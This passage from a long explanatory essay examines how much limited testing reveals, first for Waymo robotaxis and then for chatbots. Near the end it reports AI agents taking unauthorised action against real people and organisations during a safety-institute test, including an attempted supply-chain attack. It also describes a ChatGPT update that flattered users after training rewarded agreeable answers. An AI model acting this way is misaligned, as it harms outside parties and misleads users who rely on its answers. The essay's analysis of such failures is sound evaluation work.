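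However, empty cars cannot explain most of Waymo's record. Its injury count includes people outside the car. Its cars' airbags also deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in airbag crashes is as large as the reduction in injuries. Having fewer people at risk also benefits the public, unless the empty trips add a lot of traffic.

### New cities, roads and weather

Waymo's published comparison covers five metropolitan areas, but its service has spread to others. In October 2026, it opened to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, and it was also carrying passengers in Las Vegas, Nashville and Orlando (Waymo, 2026). Its cars were driving in Denver by August, when one was rear-ended while yielding to a pedestrian (Metzger, 2026, *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*). One crash is too few to estimate Waymo's crash rate in Denver, just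 as two were too few in Austin.

The five-city record is still some evidence about a sixth city. Waymo's injury crash rate varies only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles across the five, although their streets and traffic differ. Carol Flannagan, a crash researcher at the University of Michigan, considers this kind of consistency a reason for more confidence in the results. The human benchmark varies much more, from 1.95 to 6.71. A new city with unusually safe human drivers could therefore show a much smaller percentage reduction even if Waymo's cars drove as well as before.

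Snow requires a larger extrapolation. Denver gets plenty of snow, but Waymo acknowledges that the cities in its comparison have no appreciable snowfall, so 271 million miles provide almost no direct evidence about driving in it. Engineers can test in snow before carrying passengers, but the public cannot learn from the crash record how well those tests worked.

The comparison leaves out freeways too, because Waymo has driven relatively few miles on them. Freeways have fewer pedestrians and junctions than city streets, but crashes on them happen at higher speeds. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues) provides human crash rates for freeways, so that researchers can make the comparison once Waymo has driven enough miles on them. Publishing these rates in advance also makes it harder for the company to choose a flattering benchmark later.

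Like any crash count, Waymo's also misses bad driving that ends without a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus.

### Which version earned the record?

Waymo's total combines miles from all its software and hardware versions. The company defends this as normal practice in vehicle safety research, and notes that most of the miles are recent because its fleet has grown so fast. More than 80% of the total dates from after 2024. Because of this growth, the IIHS study covers less than a fifth of the mileage, and mostly older software.

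Some changes to a system give little reason to doubt that its old record still applies. When Waymo introduced a new version of its Ojai vehicle in October, the differences it announced were a silver finish, new trim and seats, and a wireless phone charger. New sensors or a rewritten driving program would be a much better reason for doubt.

A large fleet can test a new version quickly, at least for common crashes. Waymo drives over 4 million miles a week. If every car ran the new software, the human crash rate would produce about 15 injury crashes in the first week and Waymo's usual rate about three, so a week would normally be enough to tell the two rates apart. Ruling out the human rate would take nearly four weeks without a crash for serious crashes, and about eight months without one for fatal crashes.

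A new version that is less safe than the last one but still safer than human drivers is much harder to detect. If an update tripled Waymo's rate of serious crashes, the fleet would still have a better than even chance of going a month without one. Waymo therefore relies on tests and safety reviews before it releases an update, and uses the crash record later to check whether those reviews work.

### Companies that publish no mileage

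Waymo's record does not show how reliable other companies' cars are. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*, Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily releases its driverless mileage. Federal rules require the others to report crashes but not miles.

Without mileage, Jang compared the mix of crash types. Single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them from behind. Among human drivers the two numbers are equal. But most of these driverless cars were Waymo's. Researchers also can't determine crash rates from the mix, because it would be the same for a company whose cars had ten times as many crashes of every type.

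The IIHS researchers found ten police-reportable crashes involving Zoox cars. They did not have the matching mileage, so they could not tell whether ten was high or low for the distance driven.

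## Can a catalogue of edge cases replace more testing?

A company without Waymo's mileage can search for rare failures instead of waiting for them to occur on the road. An *edge case* is a rare situation that a system may handle badly, such as a flooded street or a police officer directing traffic by hand. Engineers collect edge cases in catalogues, with one or more tests for each, and run the tests on a closed track or in a simulator. They can repeat all the tests whenever the software changes.

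Staged tests save a lot of driving. Suppose a car meets a certain situation once in 50,000 miles and mishandles it one time in five. On ordinary roads, it will fail this way about once every 250,000 miles. Engineers who stage the situation 14 times have a 96% chance of seeing at least one failure. But they can only stage situations that somebody has thought of, so a catalogue can replace mileage only if it covers nearly all of the danger.

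### Where the entries come from

Many entries in a catalogue of edge cases come from fleet logs. Engineers search the logs for hard braking, takeovers and moments when the software identified an object with low confidence, then turn the recordings into tests. Other entries come from incidents. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), for example, concerns cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. In such a report, a manufacturer formally notifies NHTSA of a safety defect and its remedy, which for a robotaxi is usually new software.

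Experts add situations to the catalogue from experience. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), Philip Koopman draws on about 30 years of work on self-driving cars for examples such as Halloween, students running across a busy road just before lectures, and a stop sign where jet fighters cross. Simulation then adds variations. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) describes experiments in which researchers blurred camera images to see how well recognition software still worked. Such software can fail to detect a person just because they are standing next to a light pole.

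One entry in the catalogue can require many tests. "Another car cuts in ahead" covers different speeds, gaps, angles, road surfaces, lighting and vehicle types. If each of those six has ten possible values, there are a million combinations. A simulator can run many of them, but simulated rain and pedestrians may not behave like real ones.

Safety standards use catalogues but do not rely on them completely. ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers cars that behave dangerously even though nothing in them has broken. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers must make the known hazardous scenarios safe and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. UL 4600, an American standard that Koopman helped write, requires a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence,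 that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It includes long lists of hazards for developers to consider, but it does not provide a set of tests that proves a car safe.

Companies can also share entries through scenario databases, such as Safety Pool, which the University of Warwick helps to run. A company can then test its cars on a situation that only a competitor's cars have met.

### When the list is too long to finish

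In a 2018 talk, Koopman compares two cars that look equally safe at the start. Each meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles. The first faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles. The second faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. Each car's maker tests for a billion miles and then fixes every kind of surprise it has seen.

| | Short-list car | Long-list car |
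|---|---|---|
| Surprises during testing | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Average appearances of each kind | 10 | 0.01 |
| Kinds seen at least once | almost certainly all 100 | about 995 of 100,000 |
| Miles per surprise after the fixes | almost certainly no surprises left | 1.01 million |

The table follows from a standard formula for rare, independent events. If something happens x times on average, the chance that it doesn't happen at all is e^(−x). That chance is e^(−10), or about one in 22,000, for each kind of surprise on the short list, and e^(−0.01), or 99%, for each kind on the long list. The makers of the long-list car have fixed ten times as many faults as their competitors, but have lowered their car's rate of surprises by only about 1%. Halving that rate would take about 69 billion miles.

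In a *heavy tail*, like the long-list car's, very many kinds of event are each very rare but together common enough to matter. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* concludes that test-driving such a car and fixing each failure may never make it acceptably safe. The car also needs to detect when it has met a surprise, so that it can respond cautiously.

Koopman's numbers are illustrative, and a 2018 slide has a question mark after the claim that real roads have a heavy tail. The best reason to suspect a heavy tail is that ordinary things combine in so many ways. For example, a person, a pole and a stop sign can appear together in scenes that require different driving. A person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign is probably waiting to cross, so a car should stop and later go. If a construction worker is holding a stop sign on a pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns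 the sign round. Fifty common features can form 230,300 different groups of four. Most of those groups would need no special treatment, but nobody can check them all by hand.

### Estimating what the catalogue lacks

Testers don't know in advance which of Koopman's cars they have, but the record of surprises contains a clue. If the same kinds keep coming back, the list is probably nearly complete. If nearly every surprise is new, most of the list is still missing. The British mathematician I. J. Good published a way to measure this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The *Good-Turing estimate* is

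chance that the next surprise is of an unseen kind ≈ f₁ / N

where N is the number of surprises so far and f₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once.

The formula works because a kind that has appeared once could easily not have appeared at all. Suppose one kind accounts for a share q of all surprises. The chance that it first appears as surprise N + 1 is q(1 − q)^N. The chance that it appears exactly once among the first N is Nq(1 − q)^(N−1), which is almost the same number when divided by N. Adding these chances up over all kinds gives the Good-Turing estimate.

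After a billion miles, each car has had about 1,000 surprises. For the short-list car, almost certainly no kind has appeared only once, so the estimate is about 0%. For the long-list car, about 990 kinds have appeared once and five twice, so the estimate is 99%. Multiplying that share by the original rate of surprises gives the rate that will remain if all the fixes work. For the long-list car, 99% of one per million miles is one per 1.01 million miles, the same answer as before. If half of a car's surprises came from each sort of list, the estimate would be about 50%, and fixing everything seen would roughly double the distance between surprises.

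The count has to come from software that stays the same during the test. If a company repaired each fault immediately, it would never see the same kind twice, so the formula would give 100% even for the short-list car. Such a company should instead track how many new kinds of fault appear over time. The short-list car would produce about 63 in its first 100 million miles and almost certainly none in its last 100 million, while the long-list car would produce about 100 at the start and 99 at the end.

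The estimate also depends on what counts as a "kind". A tester who files every problem with roadworks under one heading will have few kinds that appear only once, and the catalogue will look more complete than it is. The estimate applies only to the operating conditions of the test, so a nearly finished catalogue for Phoenix could lack most of what happens in a Denver winter. It also ignores severity, and the unseen 1% could include the deadliest surprises.

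### School buses

Koopman's calculation assumes that every fix works. If one fix in ten failed, the short-list car would still have ten kinds of surprise left and would meet one every 10 million miles. Waymo's experience with school buses suggests this assumption can be badly wrong, even for a situation that every American driver learns about.

US traffic law generally requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and to stay stopped. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it, near children who were getting off (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles that July and were adding about two million a week, so NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

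Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August, which reached much of the fleet in mid-September. The cars already had features to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and a car that had correctly stopped could now drive on because the software classified it as blocking the bus.

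If that account is right, most of the 100 million miles could not have revealed the fault, because the cars drove them with older software. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, argues that such a newly introduced fault would undermine safety claims based on mileage. The argument goes too far for crashes in general, which stayed rare, but it holds for behaviour around school buses. Engineers can guard against faults introduced by updates much better by repeating a set of school-bus tests before every release than by relying on past mileage, though whatever checks Waymo ran in August did not stop this release.

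Waymo began installing a fix on 5 November and wrote to Austin's school district that day to say updates were in place. The district's reply of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (Austin ISD, 2025), reported 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo's letter. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Some of the five cars may not have had the fix yet, because Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November.

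The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during school travel hours, a total of more than eight hours a day. Waymo refused and said it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Its formal recall, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles that already had the new software. The company linked 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

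Waymo cars were still passing stopped school buses in January. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal body that investigates transport accidents, describes one case on 12 January. An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. The NTSB is also examining an incident two days later and has not yet determined a probable cause for either.

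January's failure looked the same as the earlier ones to a child getting on the bus, but it had a different cause. The car might have passed a test of its software alone, since it stopped and asked its remote assistants a sensible question. A useful catalogue entry would need to include a test of the car and its remote assistants together.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA knew of happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. The fix therefore did not end the problem, but it may still have reduced it. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before every car had the fix, so incidents had less time to accumulate before the fix than after it.

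Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post, notes that the total count is hidden from the public, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate. It also reports Waymo's statement that it has had no citations since March. If so, Waymo has gone roughly 20 school weeks without one. By the rule of three, the upper confidence bound would be about 0.15 citations a week, a tenth of the violation rate that Austin's school district reported in autumn 2025. That would be progress if people and cameras were still catching violations as well as before.

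Human drivers also pass stopped buses, and they committed the vast majority of the thousands of violations Austin's district reported that school year, according to School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). But Austin also has far more human drivers than robotaxis. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers', while Waymo maintains that its cars were better. To settle this, researchers would need to know how many stopped buses each group met and have equally good detection everywhere. Austin's buses carry enforcement cameras, while the reports from Atlanta depended on someone happening to see the car.

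### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars had similar trouble with construction zones in 2026. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 times its cars drove into closed parts of freeways. Six were in Phoenix in April, where cars drove past signs closing a ramp. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures, but on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. The software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

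The April events and the May failures count as one kind of surprise or two depending on how the catalogue describes them. The May failures were a repeat if the entry is "closed freeway lanes", but new if it is "ramp closure signs". In the second case, a car could have passed every test based on the April events without being ready for the May ones.

The 13 entries also happened on only three days, five of them on one day in Phoenix and seven on one day in the Bay Area. When one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next may well read it correctly, but cars with identical software are likely to repeat the mistake. The 13 entries may therefore be closer to three independent trials than to 13.

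Waymo reported a recall of 3,871 vehicles on 12 June, before it had a remedy (NHTSA, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*, 2026). New software followed within days, meant to recognise construction zones better and slow the car when it might be in one. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June.

It did not last, as a later recall report lists at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November (cited in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Waymo updated the software again on 6 November, but within days three cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones. From 11 November, California barred the company's cars from its freeways, citing "recurring incursions" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then halted freeway driving nationwide.

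Waymo's new recall covers all 4,488 of its vehicles, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. In late November the company was still working on the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events. A separate recall issued the same day concerned a collision in which a car had followed a police officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer.

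### What a pass is worth

Almost none of this shows up in Waymo's overall crash rates, which leave out freeways and count only crashes. The strongest argument for catalogues is that they reveal repeatable failures that a good average hides. Engineers can also learn from a catalogue what to fix, which they can't learn from a crash rate.

Some people would accept worse behaviour around school buses from cars that injure far fewer people overall, which would be reasonable if the only alternative were having no such cars. But Waymo had other options. Koopman suggests using human safety drivers, or using online tracking data to keep the cars away from buses. The district's proposed ban during school travel hours would have had a drawback, because some passengers would have taken human-driven cars instead, and those crash more often.

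The argument against relying on catalogues is easier to see if the failure rate is split in two:

failures per mile = sum over listed situations of (encounters per mile × chance of failure) + failures per mile in unlisted situations

Suppose a car meets a stopped school bus once every 2,000 miles and wrongly passes one bus in 100. That entry in the catalogue accounts for one failure every 200,000 miles. Staged tests can estimate the chance of failure, but only road data can show how often the situation arises. The tests also don't measure the risk from situations missing from the catalogue. The long-list car could pass tests for all 995 kinds of surprise its makers had found and still meet a new one every 1.01 million miles.

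Even for a situation in the catalogue, passing a test is weaker evidence than it looks. Waymo's school-bus fix went through what the company calls "successful validation" before release. If a car handled 30 staged buses without an error, the upper 95% confidence bound on its chance of failure would still be about 10% per bus. A fleet that met 1,000 stopped buses a week could illegally pass nearly 100 of them and still be consistent with that test result. Real buses also stop on hills, at odd angles and behind other traffic, which the staged tests may not have covered.

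A failed entry should count for much more than a passed one. A car that repeatedly drives past a staged school bus isn't ready to drive near schools, however good its average performance. Passing every entry shows only that the car's makers have dealt with the problems they know about, and testers still have to estimate its general failure rate from representative driving.

### Asking a person for help

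Koopman argues in a 2026 essay that self-driving car companies have stopped trying to list every edge case. The list is practically endless, and training a car on one case may not fix the problem, so companies rely on remote assistants for situations the car can't handle. Koopman suspects that training can fail partly because of end-to-end machine learning, in which a single system learns to turn sensor data into driving, so engineers struggle to find what will change a bad behavior. Koopman acknowledges that this explanation is speculative.

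Asking assistants for help can work in situations that nobody has listed. Suppose the long-list car recognises 90% of its surprises in time to ask, and the assistants resolve 95% of those correctly. Together they handle 85.5% of all surprises, which raises the distance between unsafe surprises from 1 million miles to 6.9 million. Fixing 995 separate faults added only 10,000 miles. If the car recognises only half of its surprises, the distance rises to just 1.9 million miles, and hiring more assistants does not increase it.

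Koopman thinks four things have to go right. First, the car has to recognise a surprise, which is hard because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. Second, the assistant has to understand the scene, which may mean reviewing what happened before the call. Third, the assistant needs enough time and enough control over the car to solve the problem. Time could run short if hundreds of cars needed help at once after a power cut or an earthquake. Fourth, the company has to keep the assistants' mistakes rare, because the car usually cannot detect them. In the January school-bus incident, the car requested help and waited, but the assistant gave the wrong answer.

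Koopman claims that every self-driving incident in the news comes down to one of these four problems. The claim is less informative than it sounds, because any mistake a car makes without calling for help counts as a failure to ask. The list is more useful as a set of things to measure. For example, Waymo's first construction-zone remedy gave remote assistants more ability to help a car that had entered a closed zone, but a car that didn't detect that it was in one would not have called them.

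Catalogues could help test this arrangement if developers did not see all the entries. An independent tester could withhold some, stage them without warning, and count how often the car handled the situation, stopped safely, or asked for help and got the right answer. The result would still depend on how closely the hidden entries resembled the surprises on real roads. But unlike the company's own list, this test would measure how the car and its assistants cope with situations the developers had not prepared for.

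## Why do a few exchanges reveal so little about a chatbot?

A chatbot's mistake can be harder to notice than a robotaxi's crash. The passenger knows about a crash at once, and a police report or an insurance claim often follows. But if a chatbot gives a voter the wrong deadline for posting a ballot, the answer is as grammatical and polite as a correct one. The voter may not learn of the mistake until the election office rejects the ballot weeks later, or may never learn of it.

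A few exchanges can fail to reveal a chatbot's faults for at least four reasons. The user may not know the right answer. Some faults appear only late in a long conversation, and others only when someone compares the conversations of many users. A chatbot may also describe its own behavior inaccurately. Asking more questions of the same kind does little to solve most of these problems.

### Wrong answers that look right

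Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, researchers working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven AI products voters' questions, worded exactly as in popular Google searches. In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, Gardner (2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. 5.9% of answers had a problem that could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

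At an error rate of 14%, five answers are all correct 47% of the time. So nearly half of the voters who asked five such questions would get five good answers, the rest would get at least one bad one, and many would not know which group they were in. The odds vary a great deal by product:

| Product | Wrong or outdated answers on voting | Chance that five answers are all correct | Chance that ten are |
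|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1 in 10 | 59% | 35% |
| Copilot | 1 in 4 | 24% | 6% |
| Claude | 1 in 3 | 13% | 2% |
| All seven together | 13.9% | 47% | 22% |

If each product gave the same number of answers, the other four (Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features) were wrong or outdated about 7% of the time on average.

People can miss even a high error rate if they don't recognise wrong answers. At an error rate of one in three, 87% of people who asked Claude five of these questions would get at least one wrong answer. But suppose a voter would recognise only one wrong answer in five, perhaps because it contradicts something she has read. She then has a 71% chance of noticing nothing wrong in five answers, and about 29% of the answers she accepts will be wrong, only slightly less than the 33% if she accepted them all.

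Omissions are even harder to notice, because a reader has to know already what is missing. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested six AI models in June with 15 practical questions about voting in each of ten US states. Seven analysts compared the replies with answers that the researchers had compiled from official sources. Of the English replies, 12% were inaccurate or outdated. Meta's Muse Spark, for example, twice gave Election Day as 4 November, a day late. Another 16% were accurate but left out something a voter could need, such as a step that officials might reject the ballot for skipping.

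The same models gave accurate and complete answers 71% of the time in English but only 55% of the time in Spanish. Someone who tries a chatbot in English and then recommends it to a Spanish-speaking relative is relying on evidence from a different language.

De la Fuente and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's citation habits and its accuracy, so users may not be able to judge an answer by its links. The two most accurate models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, cited very different numbers and kinds of sources, and Muse Spark's answers were wrong roughly as often with social media links as without them.

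A sceptical user who instead tested the chatbot with a well-known false claim about stolen elections would get too favourable an impression. When the researchers asked leading questions of that sort, all six models rejected the false claims at high rates, and none endorsed them more than 4% of the time. Yet four of the six gave incomplete, outdated or wrong answers to more than a third of the plain questions about how to vote. The claims a layperson can check tend to be famous ones that many journalists and officials have already debunked, whereas few people write about a county's rules for correcting a postal ballot.

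None of these figures measures how often chatbots give American voters wrong answers in general. De la Fuente and colleagues chose their ten states partly because election rules there had changed or were in dispute. They also reached five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the election safeguards of the consumer apps. Error rates also depend on the questions asked. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that in a test by the company Forum AI, nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error. But the two voting tests agree fairly well on ChatGPT, which both rate highly. Gardner puts its errors at one in ten, and 89% of GPT-5.5's English answers in the June test were accurate and complete.

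Sometimes even a user who checks the source will miss the error. In October 2026, a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had made up its survey data. Major poll aggregators, including The New York Times, had already included its numbers. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) found them in AI answers about 15 races. A user who followed the link would have found the same false figure on a real page. The fraud came out only because another aggregator, FiftyPlusOne, examined the firm's raw data.

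People don't seem to make up for this by being suspicious. Judging by Vafa and colleagues' scores, people would lean towards trusting the models even on questions the models got wrong. That was before they had read the wrong answers, and a well-written one could easily raise their confidence further.

Evidence from Britain is more reassuring. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied people who used chatbots to learn about politics, as about one in eight voters did around the 2024 general election. AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* reports little evidence that conversational AI leaves people less informed. This is compatible with the American results, because a chatbot can improve what most people know about the issues and still give some of them the wrong deadline. It suggests that the harm from unnoticed errors depends on the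 question, since a wrong date can keep someone from voting but a slightly wrong idea of a party's housing policy may have no effect.

### Failures that appear late in a conversation

People usually try out a chatbot with short questions that contain everything it needs. In real use, they often leave out details and add them later. For example, someone asks for a week of dinners, then mentions that one guest is vegetarian, then that the budget is £60, then that the oven is broken.

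Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, used simulated conversations to test 15 language models on six types of task. They compared each model's performance when it received the full instructions in one message with its performance when the details arrived over several turns. Performance was 39% lower on average in the longer conversations. A drop of that size would lower a score of 80 out of 100 to about 49.

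Laban and Hayashi separate a model's aptitude, roughly how it performs when things go well, from its reliability. The models kept most of their aptitude but lost a great deal of reliability. A user could therefore have an excellent long conversation on Monday and conclude that the chatbot handles long conversations well, then have a poor one about the same task on Tuesday.

They attribute this to models not recovering from a wrong turn. In the dinner example, a chatbot might settle on a week of roasts after the first message. When it learns about the oven, it may swap one dish and leave the others because it keeps building on the earlier menu, which is still in the conversation. A user who stops after the first few answers therefore sees only the most reliable part of the conversation.

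Researchers disagree about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models have the ability but misread what the user wants, and report a method that substantially reduces the loss. Whoever is right, a few short questions will not reveal the problem. The cause matters more to someone whose long conversation has already gone wrong. If the model has misread her intent, she should be able to recover much of the lost quality by opening a new chat and putting the whole request in one message.

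The problem has persisted in models released since early 2025. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, write that even the most advanced models still do worse when information arrives over several turns instead of in a single message. They also show that training can largely close the gap in smaller models. One copy of a model sees the details spread over a conversation and learns to respond like another copy that sees them all at once. The trained models reached 92–100% of their single-message performance. A chatbot trained this way might perform well in long conversations, but users can't tell that from a short one.

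Long conversations can weaken safeguards as well as the quality of the work. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published after people had used ChatGPT during acute crises, acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model’s safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. A parent or journalist who tested it with one alarming sentence would have seen the hotline suggestion but not the later failure.

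OpenAI has since reported large improvements. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts that cut unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the company said the updated model was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. In 2026, OpenAI tested giving the model short summaries of safety-relevant context, and reported that safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant. The company still describes recognising risk that only becomes clear over time as a "difficult, long-term challenge".

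The 95% comes from the company's own difficult test cases, so it doesn't mean that one in twenty ordinary long chats goes wrong. Such a claim would also be hard for an outsider to check. By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate above 5% takes about 60 long conversations without a failure. At an hour each, that is a week and a half of full-time work, and someone has to read every message.

### Patterns across many users

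*Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It is difficult to detect from one conversation. Suppose a candid adviser would praise 30% of business plans and a sycophantic one would praise 80%. A user who hears that her plan is excellent can't be sure which adviser she has, because both often praise plans and she may have good reasons to agree. Someone who read 1,000 conversations with one of these advisers would see about 300 plans praised if it was candid and 800 if it was sycophantic, and could easily tell which it was.

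OpenAI was in a position to see such a pattern but missed one. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

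OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models partly by scoring their responses and adjusting the models to produce more responses like those that score well. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the new score and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

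Before release, the model's results on fixed sets of test questions generally looked good. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, where a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. The checks OpenAI required before release did not include a test for sycophancy, though its staff had discussed the risk for some time.

A larger trial would not have helped. The A/B test measured whether people liked the answers, and flattery tends to make people like an answer, so users rated some of the failures as successes. With ten times as many users, OpenAI would have had a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity and more confidence in a bad decision.

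OpenAI's least formal check on each new model is a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model before release. Some of the staff warned that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company trusted the favourable numbers over these impressions, and later called that the wrong decision.

This is good evidence that a brief look by an expert can be useful. These testers had dealt with earlier versions and knew in detail how OpenAI wanted the model to behave, so they had something to compare it with. They were also looking at its manner, which affects nearly every answer, so a change can show in the first few conversations, while a rare error might not turn up in a hundred.

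This case is limited evidence, though. The testers did not identify sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. They also spent a significant amount of time with the model, so their testing was brief only compared with a trial on thousands of people. OpenAI's account also covers just one update that turned out badly, so it doesn't show how often testers have felt uneasy about models that turned out fine.

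That false-alarm rate matters a lot. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault of this kind, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 100 updates, they would feel uneasy about eight faulty ones and 18 sound ones, so an update that made them uneasy would have a 31% chance of a serious fault. This is too low to prove that anything is wrong, but it is about three times the original 10%, and easily high enough to justify delaying the release for a few days to find out what is bothering them. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, is somewhat sympathetic to OpenAI. It estimates that the company had hundreds of signals to weigh before release, and observes that slightly odd models are common and that testers can talk themselves into almost any opinion of one.

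OpenAI has since said that it will block releases based on testers' impressions that something is off, even when the A/B tests look good, and that it will test for sycophancy directly. The direct tests probably matter more, because OpenAI can repeat them on every update, while the impressions depend on who happens to be testing that week.

### When a chatbot describes its own behaviour

A chatbot's answers about its own conduct are usually sensible, but they are weak evidence of how it will behave. People ask chatbots whether they invent facts, keep secrets or would ever help someone commit a crime, just as they might ask a person how he or she would behave.

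Some misconduct comes to light only when a system has a task to carry out, as in a recent case involving AI agents rather than a chatbot. In July 2026, AISI was running a routine test of AI agents' hacking ability when its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes sustained, unauthorised action by the agents against real people and organisations. The institute had given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters to find out the most they could do.

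In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, an analysis of why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). In September, AISI had reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

Asking a model whether an attack is harmful tests whether it can recognise harm, but not how it acts while pursuing a goal in a task. Similarly, a driver who knows the speed limit may still exceed it. Suppose two models both describe an attack as harmful 95% of the time, but one never attacks and the other attacks in half of all runs. Asking them that question would not distinguish them, however many times it was repeated.

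The July test was extreme, with some safety filters off and tools that ordinary chatbot conversations do not involve, so it cannot show how often everyday chatbots act against their descriptions of themselves. A model's statements may also predict its behavior better in simple situations.

An ordinary user can judge a chatbot better by giving it a task than by interviewing it. Someone who wants to know whether it invents references could ask, and it would probably answer that it tries not to. She would learn more by requesting five references on a subject and looking each one up. The chatbot's standard warning that it can make mistakes doesn't help her tell good answers from bad ones either, because it appears under both.

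### What a careful user can learn in ten exchanges

Ten exchanges are still useful if the user chooses them well. She could use the first four to ask questions whose answers she already knows or has just looked up. If the chatbot gets one in three such questions wrong, she has an 80% chance of catching at least one error. That chance falls to 34% if it gets one in ten wrong, and to 4% if it gets one in 100 wrong.

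Those questions should resemble the ones she plans to ask later. An accountant who wants help with tax returns should ask about this year's thresholds and an awkward exemption, because a chatbot that correctly explains what income tax is may still get either wrong. It also helps to ask about details that vary from place to place or changed recently. In the June voting test, 20% of the English answers from the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro were outdated.

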